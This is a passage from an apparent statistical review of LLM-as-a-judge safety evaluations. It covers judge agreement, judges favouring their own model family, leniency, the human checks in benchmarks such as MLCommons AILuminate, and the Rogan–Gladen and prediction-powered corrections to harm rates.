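The judges agreed much better on whether a crisis was present than on how well the message handled it. They gave the same yes-or-no answer on 93% of the 3,000 messages, with an alpha of 0.80. The psychologist flagged 12 of the 173 turns, and all three judges flagged more. The published counts give the following:

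| | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises caught, out of 12 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| False alarms, out of 161 other turns | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of turns flagged (psychologist: 6.9%) | 8.1% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Youden's J | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Crossover | 11% | 36% | 17% |

Keeman and Keeman compare the flag to a smoke alarm that goes off too often rather than too rarely, which is the safe way to err for a tool used to decide whether a person should look at a conversation. The judges over-flag mainly because crises are rare in this sample. GPT-5 missed a quarter of the crises and wrongly flagged only 3% of the other turns. If 20% of turns were crises, as they might be on a service for people in acute distress, GPT-5 would flag 17.5% of turns and Gemini 19%, which is too few, while Claude would still flag too many, at 24%.

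Claude has the lowest kappa and the highest J because it raised more false alarms and caught one more crisis. A difference of one crisis out of 12 means little, since the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 9 out of 12 runs from 47% to 91%.

### How much of the 0.99 premium is leniency

Gemini gave Google's messages an average score of 4.14, while the other two judges averaged 3.16 on the same messages. Keeman and Keeman call the difference, 0.99 from the unrounded averages, a self-preference premium. The equivalent figures for GPT-5 and Claude are both −0.12, which they read as mild self-criticism.

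A judge's average score for a model's messages has four parts:

score = overall average + judge's leniency + quality of the messages + this judge's particular favour for this model

If a judge scores its own messages differently from other models' messages, its overall leniency can't explain the gap, but a difference in quality might. Comparing several judges on the same messages rules out quality as the explanation, but the judges may differ in leniency. Researchers can subtract both effects only when every judge grades every model.

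*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates of a judge's bias toward its own model family can mislead if they don't account for answer quality. Four families of open-weight models graded one another's answers to general chat prompts, producing 9,312 judgments. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed strongly biased (0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004), but these figures had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of the families' answers. When they instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, all four families got extra support from their own judge, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

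Their judges picked the better of two answers, so no judge could be lenient to every model, and comparing judges on the same answers was enough. A judge that scores from 0 to 5 can be lenient to every model, so the 0.99 premium, which compares judges on the same messages, still includes Gemini's general leniency.

The published averages are enough to work out, to within a few hundredths of a point, how far apart the judges were on each company's messages:

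| Messages written by | Gemini minus GPT-5 | Gemini minus Claude | Gemini minus the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Gemini was 0.56 points more lenient than the other judges on the other two companies' messages. Subtracting that from the premium leaves about 0.43. Over all 3,000 messages, Gemini was 0.70 points more lenient, and subtracting that instead would leave only 0.29. But the 3,000 include Google's messages, so the second subtraction also removes part of any favour towards Google. In both cases, general leniency accounts for more than half the premium.

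Even the remaining 0.43 is poor evidence that Gemini favours Google. It comes entirely from the comparison with Claude, which graded Google's messages exceptionally harshly. Gemini was about half a point more lenient than GPT-5, no matter which model wrote the message.

The same adjustment changes Claude's result much more. Claude scored Anthropic's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored all other messages 0.89 points lower than they did. Relative to its usual strictness, Claude favoured Anthropic's messages by 0.77 points, more than Gemini favoured Google's. GPT-5's adjusted figure is −0.08.

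Claude may not be biased either. All three judges gave Google's messages their lowest average, but Gemini and GPT-5 scored them about 0.6 points below the other companies' messages, and Claude about 1.5 points below. A judge that uses more of the scale will look biased against the weakest model and in favour of the strongest. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a regression that measures quality by human ratings. The regression estimates each judge's leniency, how steeply its scores rise with quality, and how much it raises the scores of its own answers. Using it on the mental-health study would require human scores for enough messages from each company.

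The choice of judge still greatly affects how these models compare. Google's model looks more than twice as far behind the others when Claude is the judge.

### Other evidence of own-family favour

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest estimate from a safety evaluation of how much judges favour models from their own family. It tested models on 500 prompts about early risks to children, such as grooming or emotional dependence on a chatbot, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. A chart of failure rates by judge showed no strong sign of favouritism. But in a regression on 7,489 verdicts, controlling for each judge's strictness and each graded model's failure rate, the odds that a judge would call an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer came from its own family. A judge that would otherwise reject 30% of a model's answers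 would reject about 23% if the model were from its family.

The regression estimates one effect for all three judges, so one judge could account for most of it. It also uses no human labels and doesn't adjust for differences in how the judges use the scale. The effect was too small to change the broad ranking of the models, whose failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 58.0%, but it could easily change the order of two models a few percentage points apart.

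*MHSafeEval* (2026), another mental-health evaluation, reports no sign that judges treat models from their own family differently, but its test was unlikely to detect this. GPT-4o mini labelled simulated counsellors' replies as harmful or not, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged the same replies. The two judges agreed on 60% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5. The study takes this as evidence against bias, arguing that bias would have raised agreement on the OpenAI model. But agreement would fall if GPT-4o mini excused harmful replies from GPT-3.5 that the Gemini judge flagged. A useful test would compare how many of each family's replies each judge flagged, allowing for how strict that judge usually is.

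Outside safety, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models score 5,364 answers to questions and summarisation tasks. After controlling for human ratings, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges didn't favour their families, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The effects were small, but similar in size to the gap that can separate two strong models, which is 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 1. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that handle both images and text, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own outputs exceptionally high scores compared with other judges.

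Familiarity is one possible cause of the own-family effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, and found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token, on average, to text from their own family. Adding this measure to their regression reduced the effect by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove causation, since better text might also be easier for judges to predict. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could favour any model that writes as it does, including another company's model trained on similar data.

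### Averaging judges when one is lenient

Researchers often average several judges' scores to cancel out individual biases. Keeman and Keeman argue that this is unsafe when one judge is much more lenient than the rest. In their main example, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the reply was warm but didn't direct them to urgent help. Gemini gave it 5 for crisis handling, and the three judges' average was above 3, so the turn didn't count as a failure. A turn fails only if the average is below 2.5, so if one judge gives a 5, the other two must average less than 1.25. Anthropic's model wrote the reply, so favouritism towards its own model family can't explain Gemini's most worrying mistake.

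Averaging the judges' scores works better when the psychologist's scores are the reference. The plain average had a higher ICC than any single judge on advice and affective complexity, and was close to the best judge on boundaries. It was clearly worse than the best judge on empathy and on crisis handling, where the evidence again comes from about 11 turns.

Constant leniency is fairly easy to correct in an average. If one of three judges adds 0.9 points to every score, the average rises by 0.3, and raising the failure threshold by the same amount cancels it. A judge that gives dangerous and good replies similar scores is harder to correct for, because no threshold can recover a distinction the judge didn't make. Gemini's ICC of 0.15 on crisis handling may be a sign of this problem. A median would limit the effect of one extreme score, but Keeman and Keeman don't test one.

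Krishna-Kumar and colleagues weighted their three judges to match human labels, mostly from parents. The best weights were 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kappa with the human labels was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for equal weights and 0.46 for a majority vote on yes-or-no verdicts. Two parents who labelled the same answers had a kappa of 0.52. The chosen weights did only slightly better than equal weights, and part of that gain may be overfitting, because an appendix gives the same 0.55 for the labels used to choose the weights.

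If the Claude judge favours Claude models, its 70% weight gives that bias more effect on their scores than the one-third weight it would have in an equal average of three judges. Grok and Kimi have no judge from their own families on the panel. The two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, but when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the results without the Claude judge, Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low rate.

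A study of replies to people with psychosis avoided the problem by keeping judges and graded models separate. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) collected 64 replies from four models to descriptions of delusions and hallucinations. Two people with guidance from clinicians but no clinical training checked each reply against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it embellished a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa with each other was 0.80, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

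Gemini 2.5 Pro matched this consensus best, with a kappa of 0.75, followed by Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, nearly equalling the best judge despite including a much weaker one. Keeman and Keeman cite this as a case of a panel failing to beat its best member, but a researcher who uses a vote doesn't need to know in advance which judge is best. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result also shows that leniency in Gemini 2.5 Flash needn't extend to a larger model of the same generation, or to a different set of questions.

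Kappa differed widely between criteria. For the majority vote, it was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. Pooling the criteria hides these differences and can itself raise kappa. Suppose one criterion applies to 90% of replies and another to 10%, and a judge says yes at those rates without reading the replies. Its kappa is zero on each criterion but 0.64 on the two together, because the pooled kappa counts matching each criterion's base rate as agreement beyond chance. This effect could account for some of the overall 0.75.

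As a remedy, Keeman and Keeman released their own judge, which is free and runs on a user's own computer. They trained it on a blend of the three judges' scores, giving Gemini little weight on the qualities most relevant to safety. They present it as independent of the large AI companies, although they built it from Gemma, a Google model. They also say it grades more faithfully than any of the three judges, but acknowledge that this is true only by construction, because they designed the blend used as the standard. Even by that standard, their figures don't support the claim, because their judge had an ICC of 0.75 with the blend on the overall score, above Gemini's 0.59 but below the roughly 0.82 of both GPT-5 and Claude. It caught 49% of the failures in the blended scores.

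## What benchmarks' own human checks can show about single models

Safety benchmark developers usually pool answers from all the graded models when they check their judge against human labels, and most report close agreement. That agreement is good evidence that the judge works on average, but comparing two models also requires knowing whether it works equally well on both.

### MLCommons: from undercounting to overcounting

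MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, published a trial version of its safety benchmark in 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 560,170 answers from 13 anonymised models. An early version of Llama Guard judged the answers and flagged 27,045 of them (4.8%).

Three annotators then labelled 1,320 answers. Half were answers Llama Guard had flagged, up to ten for each combination of model and type of harm, and half were unflagged answers spread in the same way. A majority of annotators judged 358 of the 660 flagged answers harmful, and 88 of the 660 unflagged ones. Llama Guard was therefore right on 70.4% of the sample.

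Flagged answers made up half of this sample but only 4.8% of the benchmark. Oversampling them gives annotators more harmful answers to label, but researchers then need to reweight the results, so that each label counts in proportion to the number of answers it represents. Here each flagged answer in the sample represents about 41 answers, and each unflagged one about 808. Vidgen and colleagues reweight the accuracy and report 85.6%, although their own figures give 85.1%. They don't reweight the sensitivity, where the effect is much larger:

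| | Labelled sample | Reweighted to the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human label | 34% | 15% |
| Accuracy of Llama Guard | 70.4% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of a judge that always answers "safe" | 66.2% | 84.7% |
| Sensitivity of Llama Guard | 80% | 17% |
| Specificity of Llama Guard | 65% | 97% |

The 88 misses represent about 71,000 answers, while the 358 correct flags represent fewer than 15,000. On these figures, Llama Guard missed most of the harmful answers, and the true harm rate was about three times the 4.8% it reported.

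The 17% is a rough estimate because prompts about hate made up 63% of the benchmark but only about a fifth of the sample. Still, even if annotators had found no misses on the hate prompts, the estimate would rise only to about 30%.

Vidgen and colleagues considered Llama Guard accurate enough for a trial version, but said nobody should use that version to assess the safety of real models. They also considered the sample too small to analyse by model. The safest model by Llama Guard's labels contributed 16 flagged answers and about as many unflagged ones. Each unflagged answer represents about 2,700 others, so labelling one more unflagged answer harmful would raise the model's estimated harm rate by six percentage points.

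For the full benchmark, *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) replaced Llama Guard with the combined verdicts of several judges. The researchers keep the details secret so that developers can't use the same judges as a filter to get a perfect score. Most of the tested models had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers. To catch those few, the researchers chose the judges to minimise the "false-safe" rate, the share of harmful answers that the judges pass as safe.

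The trade-off was a high false positive rate. The trial version seems to have undercounted harm, but Ghosh and colleagues expect the new judges to overcount it. They call judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and say the resulting error band can span several grades. They don't give numbers for either error rate or break the errors down by graded model. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a guide to version 1.1, still lists judge error as a source of uncertainty.

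Minimising missed harm makes sense for finding dangerous answers, but less so for measuring how common they are.

AILuminate grades most models by dividing their reported harm rate by that of a reference model. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio of up to 1.5 "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues argue that overcounting affects these grades much less because it also inflates the reference model's score. But an equal number of false alarms for both models would cancel out only if the grades used the difference between their harm rates instead of the ratio.

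Even when judges have the same error rates on every model, their errors can pull grades towards the middle. Suppose the judges have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 2%, and 2% of the reference model's answers are harmful. They would flag 3.9% of the reference model's answers as harmful, and 2% of the answers from a model that never produces harm. The ratio is 0.52, so the harmless model would get only a "Good". A model whose answers are harmful 7% of the time would have a ratio of 2.2 instead of 3.5, and would avoid a "Poor".

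The top grade, "Excellent", requires a reported harm rate of at most 0.1%. If the judges' false positive rate is higher than that, even a harmless model can't be expected to get that grade.

A newer MLCommons check, which Maple and colleagues ran for their jailbreak benchmark, is more detailed but still has few labels per model. They used 859 labelled answers from 12 models, about 72 each, all based on only 15 original prompts. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and one person labelled the rest. They also used these labels to choose the judges, which tends to make the chosen group of judges look better than it would on new answers.

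### Recent checks by other researchers

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) graded 11 models that accept combinations of text, images, video and audio. Five language models acted as judges and voted on whether each answer was harmful, and three people labelled 500 of the answers. The judges' majority verdict matched the human majority on 89.6% of those 500. Pan and colleagues attribute most disagreements to borderline severity or cultural context, and only 12.8% to real mistakes by the judges. However, they analyse 39 disagreements, while 89.6% agreement on 500 answers implies 52.

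In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes how five models respond. Agreement between their automated judge and one human annotator on 185 answers gave a kappa of 0.86. They had deliberately included extra unsafe answers, so kappa would probably be lower on the ordinary answers of a model such as GPT-4o, whose answers the judge rated unsafe only about 6% of the time. They report kappa for each language (0.81 to 0.92) but not for each graded model.

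Zhou and colleagues also compared their judge with a second one on 250 answers. One judge flagged 21 and the other 19, which they take as evidence that the headline rates don't depend on the choice of judge. But the published 95.2% agreement implies that the two judges flagged only 14 of the same answers.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) used automated judges to score the written reasoning and final answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. Three people scored 80 of these texts using the same method. Agreement between the judges and people, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for final answers and 0.71 for reasoning, slightly higher than the 0.68 and 0.62 between pairs of people.

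This is good evidence that the judges can apply individual principles. However, Li and colleagues count a text as severely unsafe if its score on any one of the 20 principles reaches 4, and the check doesn't cover this combined label. If the judges wrongly gave a score of 4 or more on 1% of principles, and their mistakes were independent, they would mislabel 18% of safe texts.

The judges undercounted harm in two further studies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, most of the errors were misses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines how the tense and language of a request affect safety. The table compares these checks with the multilingual audit in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. Some figures in the table are calculated from published ones, and a dash marks a figure that can't be worked out from the paper.

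| Check | Labelled answers | Harmful by human label | Percent agreement | Kappa | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 500 | about 43% | 89.6% | 0.78 | Similar numbers of false alarms and misses |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, main judge | 185 | 8% | 96.2% | 0.78 | 6 false alarms, 1 miss |
| Zhou and colleagues | 185 | – | – | 0.86 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 80 texts, 20 scores each | – | – | 0.71–0.74 | – |
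| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 | 41% | 89.0% | 0.77 | 8 false alarms, 58 misses |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 72% | 86.7% | 0.69 | 10 false alarms, 26 misses |

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge flags too many answers or too few. The multilingual audit and the leaderboard have almost the same kappa, but the audit's main judge flagged 20 answers as harmful where people flagged 15, while the leaderboard's judge flagged 196 where people flagged 246.

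A judge that undercounts harm in a pooled sample can overcount it in a safer model. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, and concludes that its attack success rates are conservative lower bounds. But those rates are the 10 false alarms and 26 misses as shares of all 270 answers. The published precision implies that about 194 answers were harmful and 76 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

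With these error rates, the judge's reported rate matches the true rate when the true rate is about 50%. If a model's true rate were 20%, the reported rate would be about 28%. The reported rate is therefore a lower bound only for the most vulnerable models, those with true rates above about 50%.

### How many labels one model needs

The multilingual audit had only five or six answers for each combination of model and test configuration, or about 46 for each of the four models across all nine configurations. If the main judge flagged these answers at the same rates as in the full set, it would flag about nine from Mistral Small 4, four from Gemini 2.5 Flash, three from DeepSeek and none from GPT-5.4 mini. The audit therefore contains almost no information about whether the judge can recognise harm in GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

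Across the full set, agreement between the two judges varied by model. On GPT-5.4 mini, one judge flagged 5 of 2,691 answers and the other flagged 19, but only one answer was flagged by both. They agreed on 99.2% of answers, yet kappa was 0.08. On the other three models, kappa was between 0.88 and 0.92. Because harm is so rare in GPT-5.4 mini's answers, the kappa paradox could explain its low kappa even if the judges had the same error rates on every model. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* advises against ranking GPT-5.4 mini's unsafe rate against the other models' rates.

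A standard power calculation shows how many labels a researcher would need to compare a judge's sensitivity on two models. Suppose it is 0.9 on one model and 0.7 on the other, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The average of the two sensitivities is 0.8, so the number of harmful answers needed from each model is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 62

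The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. If 5% of answers are harmful, finding 62 takes about 1,240 random labels per model. Smaller differences and safer models need many more:

| Sensitivity on the two models | Harmful answers per model | Random labels per model, 40% harmful | 5% harmful | 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 62 | 155 | 1,240 | 3,100 |
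| 0.9 and 0.8 | 199 | 498 | 3,980 | 9,950 |

None of the pooled checks with a known number of models comes close. Pan and colleagues had about 45 labels per model, Zhou and colleagues about 37, and Li and colleagues about five. Pan and colleagues' sample averaged about 20 harmful answers per model, but probably included only four or five from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the lowest harm rates on most kinds of input. A breakdown by model would have been especially useful for this sample, because four of the 11 graded models were Gemini models and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five judges.

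False positive rates are easier to compare because most answers are safe, but small differences matter more. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 safe answers per model. That difference could account for the whole gap between Gemini and DeepSeek in the multilingual study, where the main judge rated an average of 8.1% of Gemini's answers and 6.1% of DeepSeek's as unsafe.

The gap between Mistral, at 19.2%, and GPT-5.4 mini, at 0.2%, is much better supported. The audit's pooled false positive rate was 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. Even if the false positive rate were 15% on Mistral's answers, about 5% of those answers would have to be truly harmful to produce a reported rate of 19.2%. A pooled check can therefore support a large difference between models without supporting a small one.

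### Why oversampling flagged answers doesn't solve the problem

Oversampling flagged answers improves the estimate of how many flags are correct, but it can worsen the estimate of sensitivity, because the harmful answers the judge missed are among the unflagged ones.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2%. A random sample of 1,240 answers would contain about 12 misses, meaning harmful answers the judge didn't flag. If the researcher instead labelled 620 flagged and 620 unflagged answers, they would find about 420 correct flags but only six or seven misses. After reweighting, the standard error of the sensitivity would be about 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the random sample.

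A better approach is to oversample answers that a different judge flagged, since those may include harm the first judge missed, as long as every answer keeps a known chance of selection.

*MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing the safety of models that handle several kinds of input, acknowledges that its raw agreement between judge and humans doesn't represent its full set of answers, because it used the judge's labels to sample answers for human review. The multilingual audit didn't oversample flagged or unflagged answers, and it took nearly equal numbers from groups of nearly equal size, so reweighting hardly changed its kappa, from 0.780 to 0.783.

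### A rare breakdown by model

*AI Security Leaderboard* reports some of its judge's error rates by graded model. The judge missed 24.7% of the successful jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those of Grok 4.3, the two highest rates of any model. Its false positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model.

Going by the miss rates, the judge seems to have been about equally bad at catching harm in these two models. The pooled rate was 23.6%, higher than the rate for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini must account for at least about a third of the 246 successful jailbreaks in the sample. But even with 90 successful jailbreaks from each model, the margin of error on the difference between their miss rates would be about 12 points either way, so the breakdown is evidence against very large differences but can't rule out smaller ones.

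Differences between types of harm were larger. The judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks about biology and 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. Its sensitivity could therefore differ between two models, as with Models E and F, just because their failures concern different subjects.

### Some models' answers are harder for people too

Low agreement between a judge and a person can have causes other than judge error. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models about government actions that restrict a right, such as detention without charge during an emergency. GPT-4.1 scored each answer on a five-point scale for how strongly it endorsed the action. Two graduate students scored 100 answers from six models to check GPT-4.1's scores.

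The students gave the same score to 56% of the answers and came within one point on 95%, with a kappa of 0.43. They gave the same score to only 2 of the 11 answers from GPT-4o (18%), compared with about 61% of the other 89.

With 11 answers, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's agreement runs from 5% to 48%. The p-value for its difference from the other models is about 0.06, after allowing for the fact that it was singled out as the lowest of the six. If GPT-4o had been chosen in advance, p would be about 0.01, which would be fairly convincing. The task also differs from labelling answers as harmful or safe, since two people can score an answer one point apart on a five-point scale and still agree that it is acceptable.

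If the effect is real, it limits how well any judge can appear to perform. When two people give different scores, a judge can match at most one of them. Its average agreement with the two people therefore can't exceed

(1 + agreement between the people) / 2

That limit is 59% on GPT-4o's answers and 80% on the others, so a judge could apply the scale equally well to every model and still seem much worse on GPT-4o. Over all 100 answers, the limit is 78%, and GPT-4.1 came fairly close with an average of 71%. It matched one student on 80% of answers and the other on 62%. That 18-point difference also shows how much a check with only one annotator, such as Zhou and colleagues', can depend on who the annotator is.

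## Correcting judge scores, and a comparison that came out backwards

Researchers who have checked a judge against human labels can use the same labels to correct its reported harm rate. The correction is reliable when enough of the labels are for responses from the model being graded. If the labels are for a different model's responses, correcting the scores can make a comparison between models less accurate.

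### Solving for the true harm rate

The reported harm rate m rises with the true rate p along the straight line m = (1−Sp) + J·p. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by Youden's J gives the true rate:

p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. For Model B, where the example judge reports a harm rate of 29.2%, it gives

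(0.292 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.272 / 0.68 = 0.40

This is the true rate. The same formula corrects Model A's reported 3.36% to the true 2%. Multiplying by precision gave only 28% for the other model and 1.4% for Model A.

The results are exact only because the example's error rates are known exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. If the estimated specificity for Model A were 0.96 instead of the true 0.98, the formula would give a harm rate of about −1%.

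*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of this uncertainty. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

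The best mix of calibration labels depends on the model being graded. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first, then choosing the mix that gives the narrowest confidence interval. With the example judge, the best mix for Model A, where false alarms matter most, is about 15 safe answers for every harmful one. For Model B, it is about two harmful answers for every safe one.

### Starting from the human labels

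Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make them more precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that Fiedler, discussed below, recommends for judges. For a harm rate, it works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of the graded model's answers and calculate the share that is harmful.
2. The judge labels the same sample and a much larger set of the model's other answers.
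3. If the judge flags more answers in the large set than in the sample, the sample probably contained too little harm by chance, so the researcher raises the human estimate. If the judge flags fewer, the researcher lowers it.

Written as a formula, with h for the human harm rate in the sample,

estimate = h + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. Suppose people label 1,000 of Model B's answers and find 38% harmful. The judge flags 27.8% of that sample and 29.2% of 10,000 other answers, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. The best λ is about 0.72, so the estimate is 38% + 0.72 × 1.4%, or 39%. If the judge's labels carried no information about the human ones, λ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 38%.

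The table shows the 95% margin of error for each method, in percentage points, with 1,000 random human labels and 10,000 judge labels per model:

| | Model A (true rate 2%) | Model B (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 | ±3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.5 | ±3.1 |
| PPI++ | ±0.7 | ±2.2 |

On Model A, using the human labels for a Rogan–Gladen correction would give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and counting the harmful answers among those labels. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

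In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that even the basic form of prediction-powered inference, with λ fixed at 1, is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

PPI++ doesn't assume anything about the judge's error rates, but the human-labelled answers must be a random sample from the model being graded, answering the same kinds of prompts. Rogan–Gladen requires a sensitivity and a specificity that hold for that model. These could in principle come from other data, which makes the method attractive to anyone who has labels for one model and wants to grade another.

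### When error rates can be reused

Shared calibration applies a judge's error rates, estimated on one model, to another model. Model-specific calibration uses separate labels for each graded model, which multiplies the amount of labelling needed.

Lee and colleagues argue for reuse, showing that Rogan–Gladen stays accurate when the base rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates on harmful and safe answers are the same in both sets. Other corrections fail under the same conditions. The example judge undercounts Model B's harm by 10.8 points, so basic prediction-powered inference with Model B's labels would add 10.8 points to the judge's 3.4% for Model A and give 14.2%. Rogan–Gladen with Model B's error rates gives the correct 2%.

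The argument is sound if the assumption holds. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both sets, but the same judge can still have different error rates on different models. They simulate reuse with constant error rates, and in their Chatbot Arena test they calibrate the judge for each model with labels from that model's own comparisons. They acknowledge that answer length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

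*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, then corrected the results with error rates from 164 labelled pairs. None of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the paper applied the same correction to pairs that did, calling the assumption "plausible but untested". Edwards and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group being compared unless there is reason to think they are equal.

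The size of the error from reuse follows from the Rogan–Gladen formula. Suppose a researcher corrects a new model's score with error rates from an old one. The corrected rate is then wrong by

[p × (Se new − Se old) − (1−p) × (Sp new − Sp old)] / J old

where p is the new model's true rate. If 40% of its answers are harmful and the judge's sensitivity is five points lower on them, the corrected rate is 2.9 points too low when J is 0.68, and 10 points too low when J is 0.2. A weak judge therefore magnifies even a small difference in error rates.

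Specificity matters more when harm is rare. If 2% of the new model's answers are harmful and the judge's false positive rate is two points higher than on the old model, the corrected rate is 4.9% instead of 2%.

Shared calibration divides the raw difference between two models' scores by J, so it can't change their order as long as J is positive. If the raw scores put the models in the wrong order, the correction widens the gap between them.

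### A reversal on biology questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in a test of correctness, not safety. The test compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so each model's true accuracy was known. The main judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

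In this test, sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Fiedler used a random third of the 717 biology questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison. For shared calibration, Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma 3 as a new model without labels.

| Biology, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
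|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy reported by the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Accuracy corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Mistral Large accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's. It also accepted most of the incorrect answers from both. Gemma 3's raw score was therefore 12.7 points below Qwen's, although Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points ahead. Shared calibration divided the 12.7-point gap by Qwen's J of 0.382, which widened it to 33 points.

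Even Qwen's corrected accuracy was 14 points too low, although the correction used labels for Qwen's own answers. The judge's acceptance rate for Qwen's answers in the comparison set was about five points lower than expected from the calibration labels, and dividing by J magnified that error too.

The next table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's for each method, with 95% intervals in brackets, for biology and for mathematics, where the two models were almost equal:

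| Method, Mistral Large as judge | Biology (true difference +0.048) | Mathematics (true difference +0.003) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan–Gladen, model-specific | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
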